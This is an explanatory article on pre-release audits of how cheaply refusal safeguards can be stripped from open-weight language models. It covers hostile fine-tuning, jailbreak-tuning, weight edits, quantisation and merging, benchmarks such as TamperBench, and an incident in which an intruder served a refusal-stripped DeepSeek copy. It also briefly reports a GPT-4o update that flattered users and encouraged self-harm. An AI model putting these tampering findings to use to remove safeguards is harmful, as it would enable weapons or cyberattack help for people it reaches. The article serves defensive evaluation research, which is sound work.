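# Pre-release audits of how easily safeguards can be removed from open-weight AI models

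## What an open-weight release is and why its safeguards can be removed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, but some changes to the parameters remove the refusals. In a safeguard-removal audit, the developer or an outside tester measures how much effort that removal takes before the parameters are made public.

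### Weights, fine-tuning and release

The language models behind chatbots are neural networks, large webs of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that set those strengths, and they largely determine what the model produces for a given input. In pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing power, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model learns patterns from an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which fits the model to a task or makes it behave in a certain way. Because fine-tuning only adjusts the weights further, anyone who has the weights can do it.

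The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September 2026. It has 552 billion parameters and a licence that permits commercial use, as Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. DeepSeek sells access to the model through its own servers and also offers the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most open-weight releases are not strictly open source, because developers publish the weights but keep back the training code and data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They add that people want open weights because researchers who could never afford the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs can still study one, and organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines.

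A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which deters casual users, but downloaded copies keep working. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) describes release as "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo the release. It also cannot make anyone install a repaired version.

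### Three kinds of protection

Developers protect models from misuse in three main ways. The most familiar is trained refusal, in which the developer fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests. The second is to filter dangerous material out of the pre-training text so that the model never learns it. The third is service-level guardrails, which are separate programs that run alongside the model on the developer's servers and screen users' inputs and the model's answers. The developer can also watch for abuse and close accounts.

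Trained refusal and missing knowledge are properties of the weights, so they are included in the download, but guardrails stay on the developer's servers. Some developers do publish a filter with their weights. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, considers this worthwhile against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, but says that anyone can trivially switch such a filter off. Casper and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

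A safety score measured through a developer's own website reflects all the protections together, and may depend heavily on filters that people who download the model don't have to run. For an open-weight release, the relevant score is that of the weights alone.

### Why refusal comes off more easily than knowledge goes in

A model learns most of what it knows in pre-training, from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Refusal training comes later, is far smaller, and changes what the model does with its knowledge without removing it. A model that merely refuses therefore needs little further training to give dangerous help. If the model never learned the subject, someone who wants that help must first find the material and then train the model on it. This is why, in joint work by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, models trained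 on filtered data resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times better than models with defences added afterwards.

Several studies have examined how shallow safety training is. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that refusals are weak because safety training mainly alters the first few words of a model's answer, enough to start a refusal. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated surface changes in wording from deeper changes in what a model works out, and found that surface changes made up a significant part of alignment training, especially in safety.

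The most direct evidence comes from measurements inside the models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless training material. For each original model they built a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal numbers to classify requests as harmful or harmless, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At a later point, just before the answer begins, the versions that had lost some of their refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the versions that still refused.

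So the model still had the information that a request was harmful, but the connection between that information and a refusal had weakened. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues, from the geometry of the weights, that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side that produces the refusal. Cao and colleagues caution that their probe shows what information a model's internal states carry, which may not be the information the model uses.

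*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings, and that finding a localised component behind some refusals does not show that all of a model's safety is an added filter. How easily refusals can be removed therefore has to be measured for each model. Casper and colleagues hold that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. On that view, the useful question about a release is how much fine-tuning and data that takes.

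### Deliberate tampering and accidental loss

Tse and colleagues list the loss of safeguards under both misuse and accidents. Misuse is when someone sets out to remove a model's refusals, while an accident can happen when a company adapts a model to its own work, such as answering questions about insurance claims, and the refusals weaken without anyone noticing. Both involve changing the weights, but a deliberate attacker can try several methods, keep the one that works best and check that the model is still useful afterwards.

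Fine-tuning often weakens safeguards by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* described this early on, in 2023, in GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model. Cao and colleagues made 138 harmless fine-tunes, and 84 of them raised the share of harmful requests that the model complied with by at least ten percentage points. When they repeated the same training on the same model and changed only the random starting point, the results differed by a median of five percentage points and by as much as 26. If a tester runs one fine-tune and the model still refuses harmful requests, that may be due to chance.

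An audit can treat accidental loss of safeguards as a lower bound on the loss that deliberate training could cause. If a model stops refusing after training that wasn't meant to affect refusal, then it must take very little effort to make the model comply while keeping it useful.

Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier models to come mostly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But they also note that one modified copy can reach a great many users, which makes this barrier much less protective, since only one person has to modify the model. By May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose refusals someone had removed by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

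### The Prime Intellect incident

An intruder used one of these ready-made copies in an attack on Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and runs open-weight models for customers. At 01:24 UTC on November 8, 2026, the intruder replaced the model on part of the company's hosted DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash service with a copy modified to reduce or remove refusals. The copy stayed in place for about 53 hours, until 06:35 UTC on November 10. Prime Intellect described the episode on November 19 in its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*.

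The intruder did not have to make the modified copy, because it was already publicly available two months after DeepSeek's release. The intruder left the surrounding software unchanged, including the template that formats conversations and the serving configuration, so the change in behaviour came from the weights.

Prime Intellect tested the modified weights on three public collections of harmful requests:

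- JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), has 100 requests in ten categories of misuse. Each has a harmless twin on the same topic, so that testers can also catch a model that refuses too much. Refusals fell from 98 to 1.
- StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden questions in six categories, from illegal goods to disinformation. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, chose questions with specific answers that a grader can check. Refusals fell from 304 to 2.
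- *HarmBench* (2024) covers 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone. Prime Intellect used 240 prompts, without specifying which. Refusals fell from 198 to none.

In total, the original model refused 600 of the 653 requests, and the tampered model refused 3. The original model had already failed to refuse 42 of the HarmBench prompts.

The company also used two tests to check whether the copy had kept its general abilities. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the experts who checked the questions answered them correctly and most skilled non-experts did not. The other test, τ-bench, has a model act as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The agent has company rules to follow, and its score depends on whether the order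 or booking records end up correct (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, *τ-bench*, 2024). Prime Intellect reported both results as "unaffected".

Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals, tend to make its answers worse. Altering the weights does not seem to have had this effect, at least on these two tests. However, Prime Intellect did not publish the scores, so readers cannot tell a small drop from no drop.

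The refusal counts also show only that the copy would answer, not that it could cause serious harm. Souly and colleagues deliberately picked questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, and HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success even when the content is wrong. Neither GPQA Diamond nor τ-bench measures that ability, because neither includes dangerous tasks.

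Prime Intellect contacted the affected customers and advised those who had relied on the model's refusals to review its outputs from those days. To protect privacy, the company does not log requests on this service, so it had no record of its own of what the copy had answered. It found no sign that the intruder had recorded or taken any customer's data.

The test results do not show how long it took to make that copy or how many attempts failed first. They also came two months after the weights went public, too late to affect DeepSeek's decision to release them.

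### What "audit" means

A safeguard-removal audit is a test with a fixed protocol, run before release, whose result others can check. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "audit", a review of whether an organisation follows its rules, which is roughly how Bengio and colleagues define the word.

Developers need to follow the same fixed protocol because small choices change the results. *HarmBench* found that changing only the length of the tested model's answers shifted the measured success of attacks by up to 30%, and earlier papers had used different lengths. If two developers each choose their own attacks and stopping point, nobody can compare their figures.

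Audits take place before release because an open-weight release cannot be undone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this irreversibility makes every step before release more important. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists worst-case testing before release, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities for open-weight models. Auditors need the weights for this testing because, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, sending questions to a model and reading its answers cannot assess what happens once someone modifies it.

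The results of a safeguard-removal test are awkward to check. Chao and colleagues complained in 2024 that much jailbreak research was impossible to reproduce, partly because researchers withheld their prompts. Researchers who test safeguard removal have a better reason to withhold details, since complete public instructions for the test would also be instructions for the attack. A second tester who gets the weights and the protocol in confidence can still repeat the measurement and publish whether they got the same figure.

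## What a safeguard-removal audit measures

To measure how much effort it takes to remove a model's safeguards, a tester needs scores for how harmful the model's behaviour is and how useful the model is, a way to count the attacker's effort, and a limit on how much usefulness the attacker may give up.

### Post-attack harm and removal cost

The audit uses a harm score H, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, and a usefulness score U, such as the model's mark on a general exam. U₀ is the usefulness score of the model as the developer plans to release it. The tester tries an attack a, which costs c(a), and then measures the altered model's scores, H(a) and U(a).

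The tester also sets an attack budget b and an allowed capability penalty d. An attack counts only if the altered model keeps at least (1 − d) of its original usefulness. If d is 10%, a model that scored 60 before the attack must still score at least 54.

Post-attack harm is the highest harm score that any qualifying attack reaches within the budget:

H*(b, d) = max H(a), over attacks with c(a) ≤ b and U(a) ≥ (1 − d) U₀

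Removal cost is the smallest budget that brings harm up to a chosen level h:

C(h, d) = min c(a), over attacks with H(a) ≥ h and U(a) ≥ (1 − d) U₀

This notation is not standard in the field. It generalises the rule that *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses to compare models. That rule takes the most harmful result across all attacks and settings, provided that the model's ability falls by no more than 10%.

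Suppose a tester tries three attacks on a model, with these invented results:

| Attack | Cost | Harm score afterwards | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | 0.5 | 98% |
| B | $400 | 0.8 | 95% |
| C | $100 | 0.9 | 60% |

If the tester allows a penalty d of 10%, attack C does not count. Post-attack harm is then 0.5 on a budget of $100 and 0.8 on a budget of $500, and the removal cost for a harm score h of 0.7 is $400. If d were 50%, attack C would count and the removal cost would drop to $100. A removal cost therefore means little unless the tester states h and d with it.

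Research on image classifiers has a similar pair of definitions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness either as the worst error an attacker can cause by changing an input within a set distance, or as the smallest change that causes an error. It adds that testers usually can't compute either one exactly and have to approximate.

### Where the idea came from

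Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed judging a released model by how hard it is for an attacker to adapt. They wanted adapting it to a harmful task to take so many resources that the attacker would rather start from scratch. For cases where data is scarce, they gave the released model and an untrained one the same number of training examples and compared how well each did the harmful task after fine-tuning. Where data is plentiful, they proposed comparing the computing power each model needs to reach the same level of performance. By either measure, the ideal released model gives the attacker no advantage over an untrained one.

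The small experiment used a tiny language model and a collection of professional biographies with the gendered pronouns removed. The researchers wanted the model to stay good at identifying a person's profession but become bad at identifying their gender. In an early example of an attack search, a simulated attacker had 50 tries at fine-tuning the model with different settings. The researchers repeated the whole search six times. The protected model was about as bad at identifying gender as an untrained one, and could still identify professions.

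Expecting safeguards to cost as much to remove as a model costs to train from scratch is a very demanding standard for current models, because leading ones are so expensive to train. Safeguards that cost far less to remove could still deter many attackers.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), from Domenic Rosati's group at Dalhousie University, turned the idea into a checklist for defences:

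- Resistance: under strong resistance, no amount of harmful training pushes the model past a set harm threshold. Under weak resistance, the training eventually succeeds, but takes more steps than the attacker can afford.
- Stability: the defended model does harmless tasks about as well as the undefended one.
- Generalisation: the defence also works against harmful training examples that the developer did not have.
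- Trainability: users can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the same number of steps. This condition is optional.

Weak resistance is close to a count of the training steps needed to remove a safeguard. But the checklist covers only attacks that train the model on worked examples, and it doesn't limit how much an attack may damage the model. The stability condition concerns the ability the model loses when the developer adds the safeguard.

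Researchers still test defences this way. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports resistance, usefulness and trainability for a new defence. The defence slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

### Why the result is an upper bound

No tester can try every attack. If the cheapest attack that worked cost $400, the true removal cost is at most $400, and it could be $40 if the tester missed a cheaper attack. The measured post-attack harm is a minimum, because an untried attack could do more harm.

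If every attack fails, the tester has no bound on the cost of removing the safeguards. Someone who spends $10,000 without success has learned only that those attacks fail at that price, and a different attack might succeed for less. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence is effective only if no attack can get past it.

Researchers have often found attacks that need less training than earlier ones. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best defences that other teams have tested held for only several hundred training steps. One step can use several examples, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

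Sometimes the original testers leave out a kind of attack that takes less effort than the ones they tried. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attacked models that had defences against hostile fine-tuning, without fine-tuning them. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

It can also be a small variation on an attack that the tester did try. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, removed an ability from a small language model and found that restoring it took 280 training steps. They then changed the weights without changing any of the model's answers and repeated the training on the same data, which took 25 steps. This was a single pair of runs on a harmless task, but a tester who had stopped after the first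 would have overestimated the number of steps needed about elevenfold.

Testers can check whether their attacks are too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) recommends building a version of the defence with a known weakness and running the same attack on it. If the attack misses that weakness, its failure against the real defence is poor evidence that the defence works. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) repeats older advice to double the length of an attack and confirm that it does not succeed more often, since few real attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. Even if an attack passes both checks, a stronger one might still succeed.

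A mathematical proof could in principle supply a lower bound, but it would have to cover the fastest attack in a stated set and would give no assurance about attacks outside that set. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, write that no existing method of resisting harmful training has such a guarantee. They also prove that an attacker who knows enough can undo a broad class of defences that slow training, including their own, using resources that grow only in proportion to the model's size.

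Low audit results deserve more trust than high ones. A tester who removes a model's safeguards for $50 has shown that removal is cheap, because anyone with the same skills could do it too. If the cheapest method a tester finds costs $50,000, someone else could still find a cheaper one.

### What removal cost is not

The number of harmful requests a model refuses as released is often used to judge its safeguards, but it is a poor guide to how the model will behave after tampering. It corresponds to the harm score at a budget of zero. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) asked two models of similar size about biological weapons. As released, Llama-3.1-8B answered almost none of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B answered 43%. After the same kind of tampering, they answered 98% and 99%.

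Resistance to prompts is also a separate property. A model may withstand every known jailbreak and still lose its refusals after a little fine-tuning, while Kuo and colleagues used simpler methods to defeat models that had defences against fine-tuning. An attacker with a jailbreak that works on an open-weight model doesn't need to tamper with the model, so a tester should report prompt resistance alongside how easily the safeguards can be removed.

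Testers who study worst-case capability measure how dangerous a model becomes when a skilled team trains it to do harm. OpenAI did this for its own open-weight model in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). In the notation above, this is post-attack harm at a very large budget, with H measuring skill at dangerous tasks. Two models could reach the same worst case even if one took an afternoon and the other took months, and that difference affects how many people could do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the worry is highly motivated attackers. Making safeguards harder to remove reduces the number of attackers who can do it, but any one of them can still publish a ready-made copy for everyone else.

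Marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available, also depends on other models. Henderson and colleagues pointed out that if an equally capable model is openly available, attackers can use that one. Safeguards that are hard to remove may therefore not stop attackers who can choose another model whose safeguards are easy to remove.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. It measures what an attacker gains by removing the safeguards, separately from the removal cost. Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, built the Safety Gap Toolkit to estimate this gap.

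Ideally, they write, testers would ask a model realistic, high-risk questions and have experts check the answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They used two substitutes:

- For compliance, they had a language model write 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. An automatic grader decided whether the tested model complied or refused.
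- For knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), an exam of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related subjects. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also reads the probability that the model gives to each option, so even a refusal yields an answer.

Multiplying the share of answers a model knows by the share of requests it complies with gives an estimate of its "effective dangerous capability". A model that knows 80% of the answers and complies with half of the requests scores 0.40.

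The study tested Llama-3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. It removed safeguards by fine-tuning on harmful examples, by fine-tuning on harmless ones, and, for most of the models, by editing the weights directly, without training. The table multiplies the study's published biology scores before and after the harmful fine-tuning, which was the only deliberate tampering applied to every model size. The gaps are calculated from the unrounded products.

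| Model | Before | After | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
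| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. This holds for the smallest and largest models in each family, but not for every step between them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama is more dangerous after tampering than the 8-billion one, but its gap is smaller because it already complied with 18% of the biology requests before tampering. So a small gap can mean that the safeguards are hard to remove, or that they did little in the first place. A developer could even narrow the gap by making a model refuse less. For this reason, the score after tampering is more informative than the gap.

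The table also has no usefulness condition, and adding one would change which attacks count. Harmful fine-tuning cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama's trivia score from 93% to 70%, a loss of about a quarter, so it would not count if the allowed loss were 10%. The direct edit would still count because it left the trivia score at 92%. It also made the model comply with 98% of the biology requests, compared with 73% after fine-tuning.

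The researchers list several limits. They studied only two families of models, neither with safeguards designed to resist tampering. The product is also a rough estimate, and may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in the exam. Guessing inflates it too, since a model that answered every question at random would score about 0.25 with four options per question.

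### Three cases

Llama-3.2-1B is a weak model with safeguards that are easy to remove. Ten steps of harmful fine-tuning raised its compliance with the biology requests from 2% to 58%. Its release still adds little risk, because it scored only 57% on the biology exam and anyone who wants dangerous help can download models that know much more. Qwen2.5-0.5B is an even clearer example. It complied with 74% of the biology requests as released, so it needs no tampering to reach a compliance rate of 70%, and tampering made it less dangerous.

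The safeguards of Llama-3.1-405B, the most capable Llama in the study, were also easy to remove. After 20 steps, its compliance rose from 3% to 80%, while its biology exam score stayed at 85% and its trivia score fell only from 97% to 92%. Removing its safeguards took about twice as many steps as for the smallest Llama, and each step took far more computing power. The resulting model gave the attacker a score of 0.68, compared with 0.33 for the smallest Llama. Testers who report only the number of steps would miss most of the difference between these two models.

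An audit of a model that never learned the dangerous material needs an H that counts only correct and dangerous help, so that the removal cost includes finding the missing material. If H is instead the share of requests that the model agrees to answer, the model may look harmful straight away, because it can agree readily and then give useless answers.

Even then, getting around the safeguard may be easier than it seems. Casper and colleagues describe a model trained without biothreat material that could still answer questions about biothreats when the prompt included a document with the answer. They also estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is not yet clear whether finding suitable training data is a serious obstacle.

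In their paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues dispute that filtering training data makes a model resistant at all. They used two 6.9-billion-parameter models from the UK AI Security Institute's joint work on filtering, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. After 293 steps of fine-tuning on biology questions, the unfiltered model answered 68.9% of those questions correctly and the filtered model 58.5%. When they first altered the filtered model's weights in a way that took little compute and left its answers the same, fine-tuning brought it to 69.3%.

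The experiment does not support a conclusion as strong as the researchers', which is that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance. On questions held back from training, the filtered model still scored lower, at 54.0% compared with 60.0%, and with only three runs of each, that difference could be real or due to chance. The runs were also short, while the claims for filtering concern thousands of steps.

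A similar change to the unfiltered model had the opposite effect, increasing the steps it needed to reach 60% accuracy from 125 to 225. The unmodified filtered model needed only 150. A developer could use such a change to make a model look resistant in an audit without removing any of its knowledge.

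## Which kinds of tampering an audit must cover

A measured removal cost is the cheapest success among the attacks a tester tried, so it depends on which kinds of attack the tester included. Tse and colleagues want worst-case testing to cover the full range of things that someone holding the weights could do to a safeguard. The main classes are:

- Hostile fine-tuning: further training meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.
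- Ordinary fine-tuning: further training for a legitimate purpose, which can weaken refusals by accident.
- Changes to internal activity: altering the numbers the model computes while it runs, without touching the stored weights.
- Methods that need no training: direct edits to the weights, or control over the text the model receives.
- Pruning: deleting some of the weights to make the model smaller or faster.
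- Quantisation: storing each weight less precisely, so that the model fits on a laptop or phone.
- Merging: combining the weights of two or more models to pool their skills.
- Distillation: training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

These classes overlap, since some changes to internal activity also need no training. Prompts are not strictly tampering, but an audit should test them too. Tse and colleagues also list backdoor insertion, which plants a behaviour that a hidden cue triggers. This mainly endangers people who download a copy that someone else has altered.

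Casper and colleagues point out that research on tamper resistance has mostly tested fine-tuning, and that no existing framework covers the whole range.

### Compression, merging and distillation

Most people who prune, quantise, merge or distil a model want it to be smaller, cheaper to run or better at some task, but the resulting model can also refuse harmful requests less reliably.

The evidence is best for quantisation. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 versions of six small models, most of them quantised. In ten versions, the quality of the model's writing roughly held up while its refusal rate fell by between 11 and 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama whose quality score went up. Two widely used 4-bit methods produced seven of the ten, though they accounted for only 11 of the versions tested.

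Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found smaller changes in both directions. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at spotting harm. Once a harmful answer had begun, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued it 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% for the original. A third model showed no significant change. Kaya then gave the first two models random errors of the same size as the rounding errors, and these hardly shifted refusals on average, which shows that the effect depended on the particular rounding errors rather than their size.

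Both studies include Llama-3.2-3B, and two of Kadadekar's 4-bit copies refused 21 and 23 points less often than the original. The studies used different rounding methods and prompts, so both results can be right. A tester has to compare each quantised copy with its original, using harmful requests and not just a quality score. Kaya notes that third parties often make these copies with a single command, so when a copy loses its refusals, removing them has taken almost no effort.

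There is less evidence on the other three. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that pruning (deleting) 10% or 20% of the weights severely destabilised safety training, though the effect varied with how the developer had trained the model. Pruning can also damage general ability, so a pruned model may fail the usefulness condition.

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merged models from three originals. Merging a mathematics skill into Mistral-7B, which already complied with 48% of harmful requests, raised its compliance. The same skill slightly lowered measured compliance in a Llama model and a Qwen model that had stronger refusals, although the researchers attributed most of that drop to how their graders scored copyright requests. A tester therefore can't assume that a merge that was harmless for one model will be harmless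 for another.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distilling a large model into a smaller one can erode the smaller model's existing safety training, even when the material is harmless. An audit would also need to measure how much of the large model's dangerous ability transfers to the smaller one.

### TamperBench

TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, is the field's closest thing to a standard suite. Its main experiment covers 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some are base models, which have only been pre-trained. Others were trained further into chat models, and five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

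Each model faced nine attacks. Six were hostile fine-tuning. Two of these were plain versions, one adjusting every weight and the other training only a small add-on (a method called LoRA). A third used a second language, and the other three were forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful examples with a jailbreak built in. Two more attacks were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text. The ninth, the embedding attack, left the weights alone and interfered with the model's internal representations while it ran. The suite does not include pruning, quantisation, merging or distillation.

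An automatic search tried 40 settings for each of the eight fine-tuning attacks on each of the 21 models, for a total of 6,720 trials. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers kept the most harmful result within the 10% limit on lost ability. They did not search for better settings for the embedding attack, because each run needed seven or eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning run. The embedding attack's results are therefore the furthest from a true worst case.

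The harm measure is the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and only a specific, convincing answer scores close to 1. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defences, each model's worst-case score was between 0.86 and 0.90.

The hostile fine-tuning attacks all did similar damage on average:

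| Attack | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning (competing objectives) | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuning of every weight | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning of an add-on (LoRA) | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning (backdoor) | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning in a second language | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning (style modulation) | 0.76 |

The attack at the top of the table was the most harmful for 14 of the 21 models. A tester who ran only that attack would have missed the worst case for the other seven, though perhaps not by much. The embedding attack had comparatively little effect on the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models. Ordinary fine-tuning did some damage, but less than hostile fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.85 after the hostile attacks.

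Chat training, which usually includes training to refuse, did not seem to make models consistently harder to corrupt. It seemed to help a little in the Qwen3 family. The chat version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after hostile attacks and the base version averaged 0.84, though their worst cases were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89. The pattern reversed in the Llama 3 family, where chat versions scored clearly higher than base versions at 1 billion parameters and only slightly higher at 3 and 8 billion.

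The components of the score help explain this. After tampering, the chat and base versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama each refused about 10% of the time, but the chat version's harmful answers were slightly more specific and convincing. It had learned to follow instructions well and kept that skill after the tampering. The chat version of Qwen3-4B refused more often than its base version (15% compared with 9%) and gave harmful answers of slightly lower quality.

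Low scores can also come from a lack of ability rather than tougher safeguards. The smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 after hostile attacks, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter one, yet the two refused at almost the same rate. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less persuasive.

Hossain and colleagues also tested two larger models, with 30 trials per search. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. After one form of jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88, about the same as the smaller model's 0.89. The larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones in these checks, but the checks cover only two larger models and two attacks.

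The researchers acknowledge that they studied only safeguards based on refusal, leaving out models that never learned the dangerous material, and that they did little testing above 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is about eight times the size of the largest model they attacked. The main results also rest on a single harm score, which correlates only moderately (0.54 to 0.71) with three other safety tests. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, uses several safety tests because an audit it cites found that different tests led to different conclusions about models from the same family.

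### What tampering results predict about other attacks

No suite can include every attack, so it matters whether results from the attacks tested carry over to untested ones. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied this in 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been through some form of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget a subject, in this case hazardous biology. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each version and recorded how much each attack raised the version's score on the WMDP biology exam.

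On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The researchers then tested a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, known only to the institute's own researchers on the project, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. If fine-tuning recovers little from a model of this kind, prompts will probably not recover much more.

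That rule of thumb is useful, but the fine-tuning result is a usually cautious estimate of a model's worst behaviour, not an upper bound, because the secret attack beat fine-tuning in five of the 65 models. Tse and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds".

Pruning and ordinary fine-tuning were weaker attacks, but they tended to work better on the models where the prompt attacks, including the secret one, also worked better. They are therefore useful for predicting which models are easier to break, even when they don't show the worst case.

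Che and colleagues also found that three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation between models in their results on the 11 attacks. They then predicted each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results on four other attacks. The predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and at 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. The best sets of four usually mixed attacks from several families. An auditor with a limited budget would probably learn more from a few very different attacks than from many variations on fine-tuning.

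All of these models derive from one 8-billion-parameter model, and others may behave differently. The attacks used to represent unknown ones were all prompt attacks, so the study does not show that fine-tuning results predict the effects of quantisation or merging. The researchers repeated the work on nine models trained for refusal. Fine-tuning again tended to be more effective than prompt attacks, but the sample was too small to establish whether the two kinds of result are correlated.

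### The weakest point sets the result

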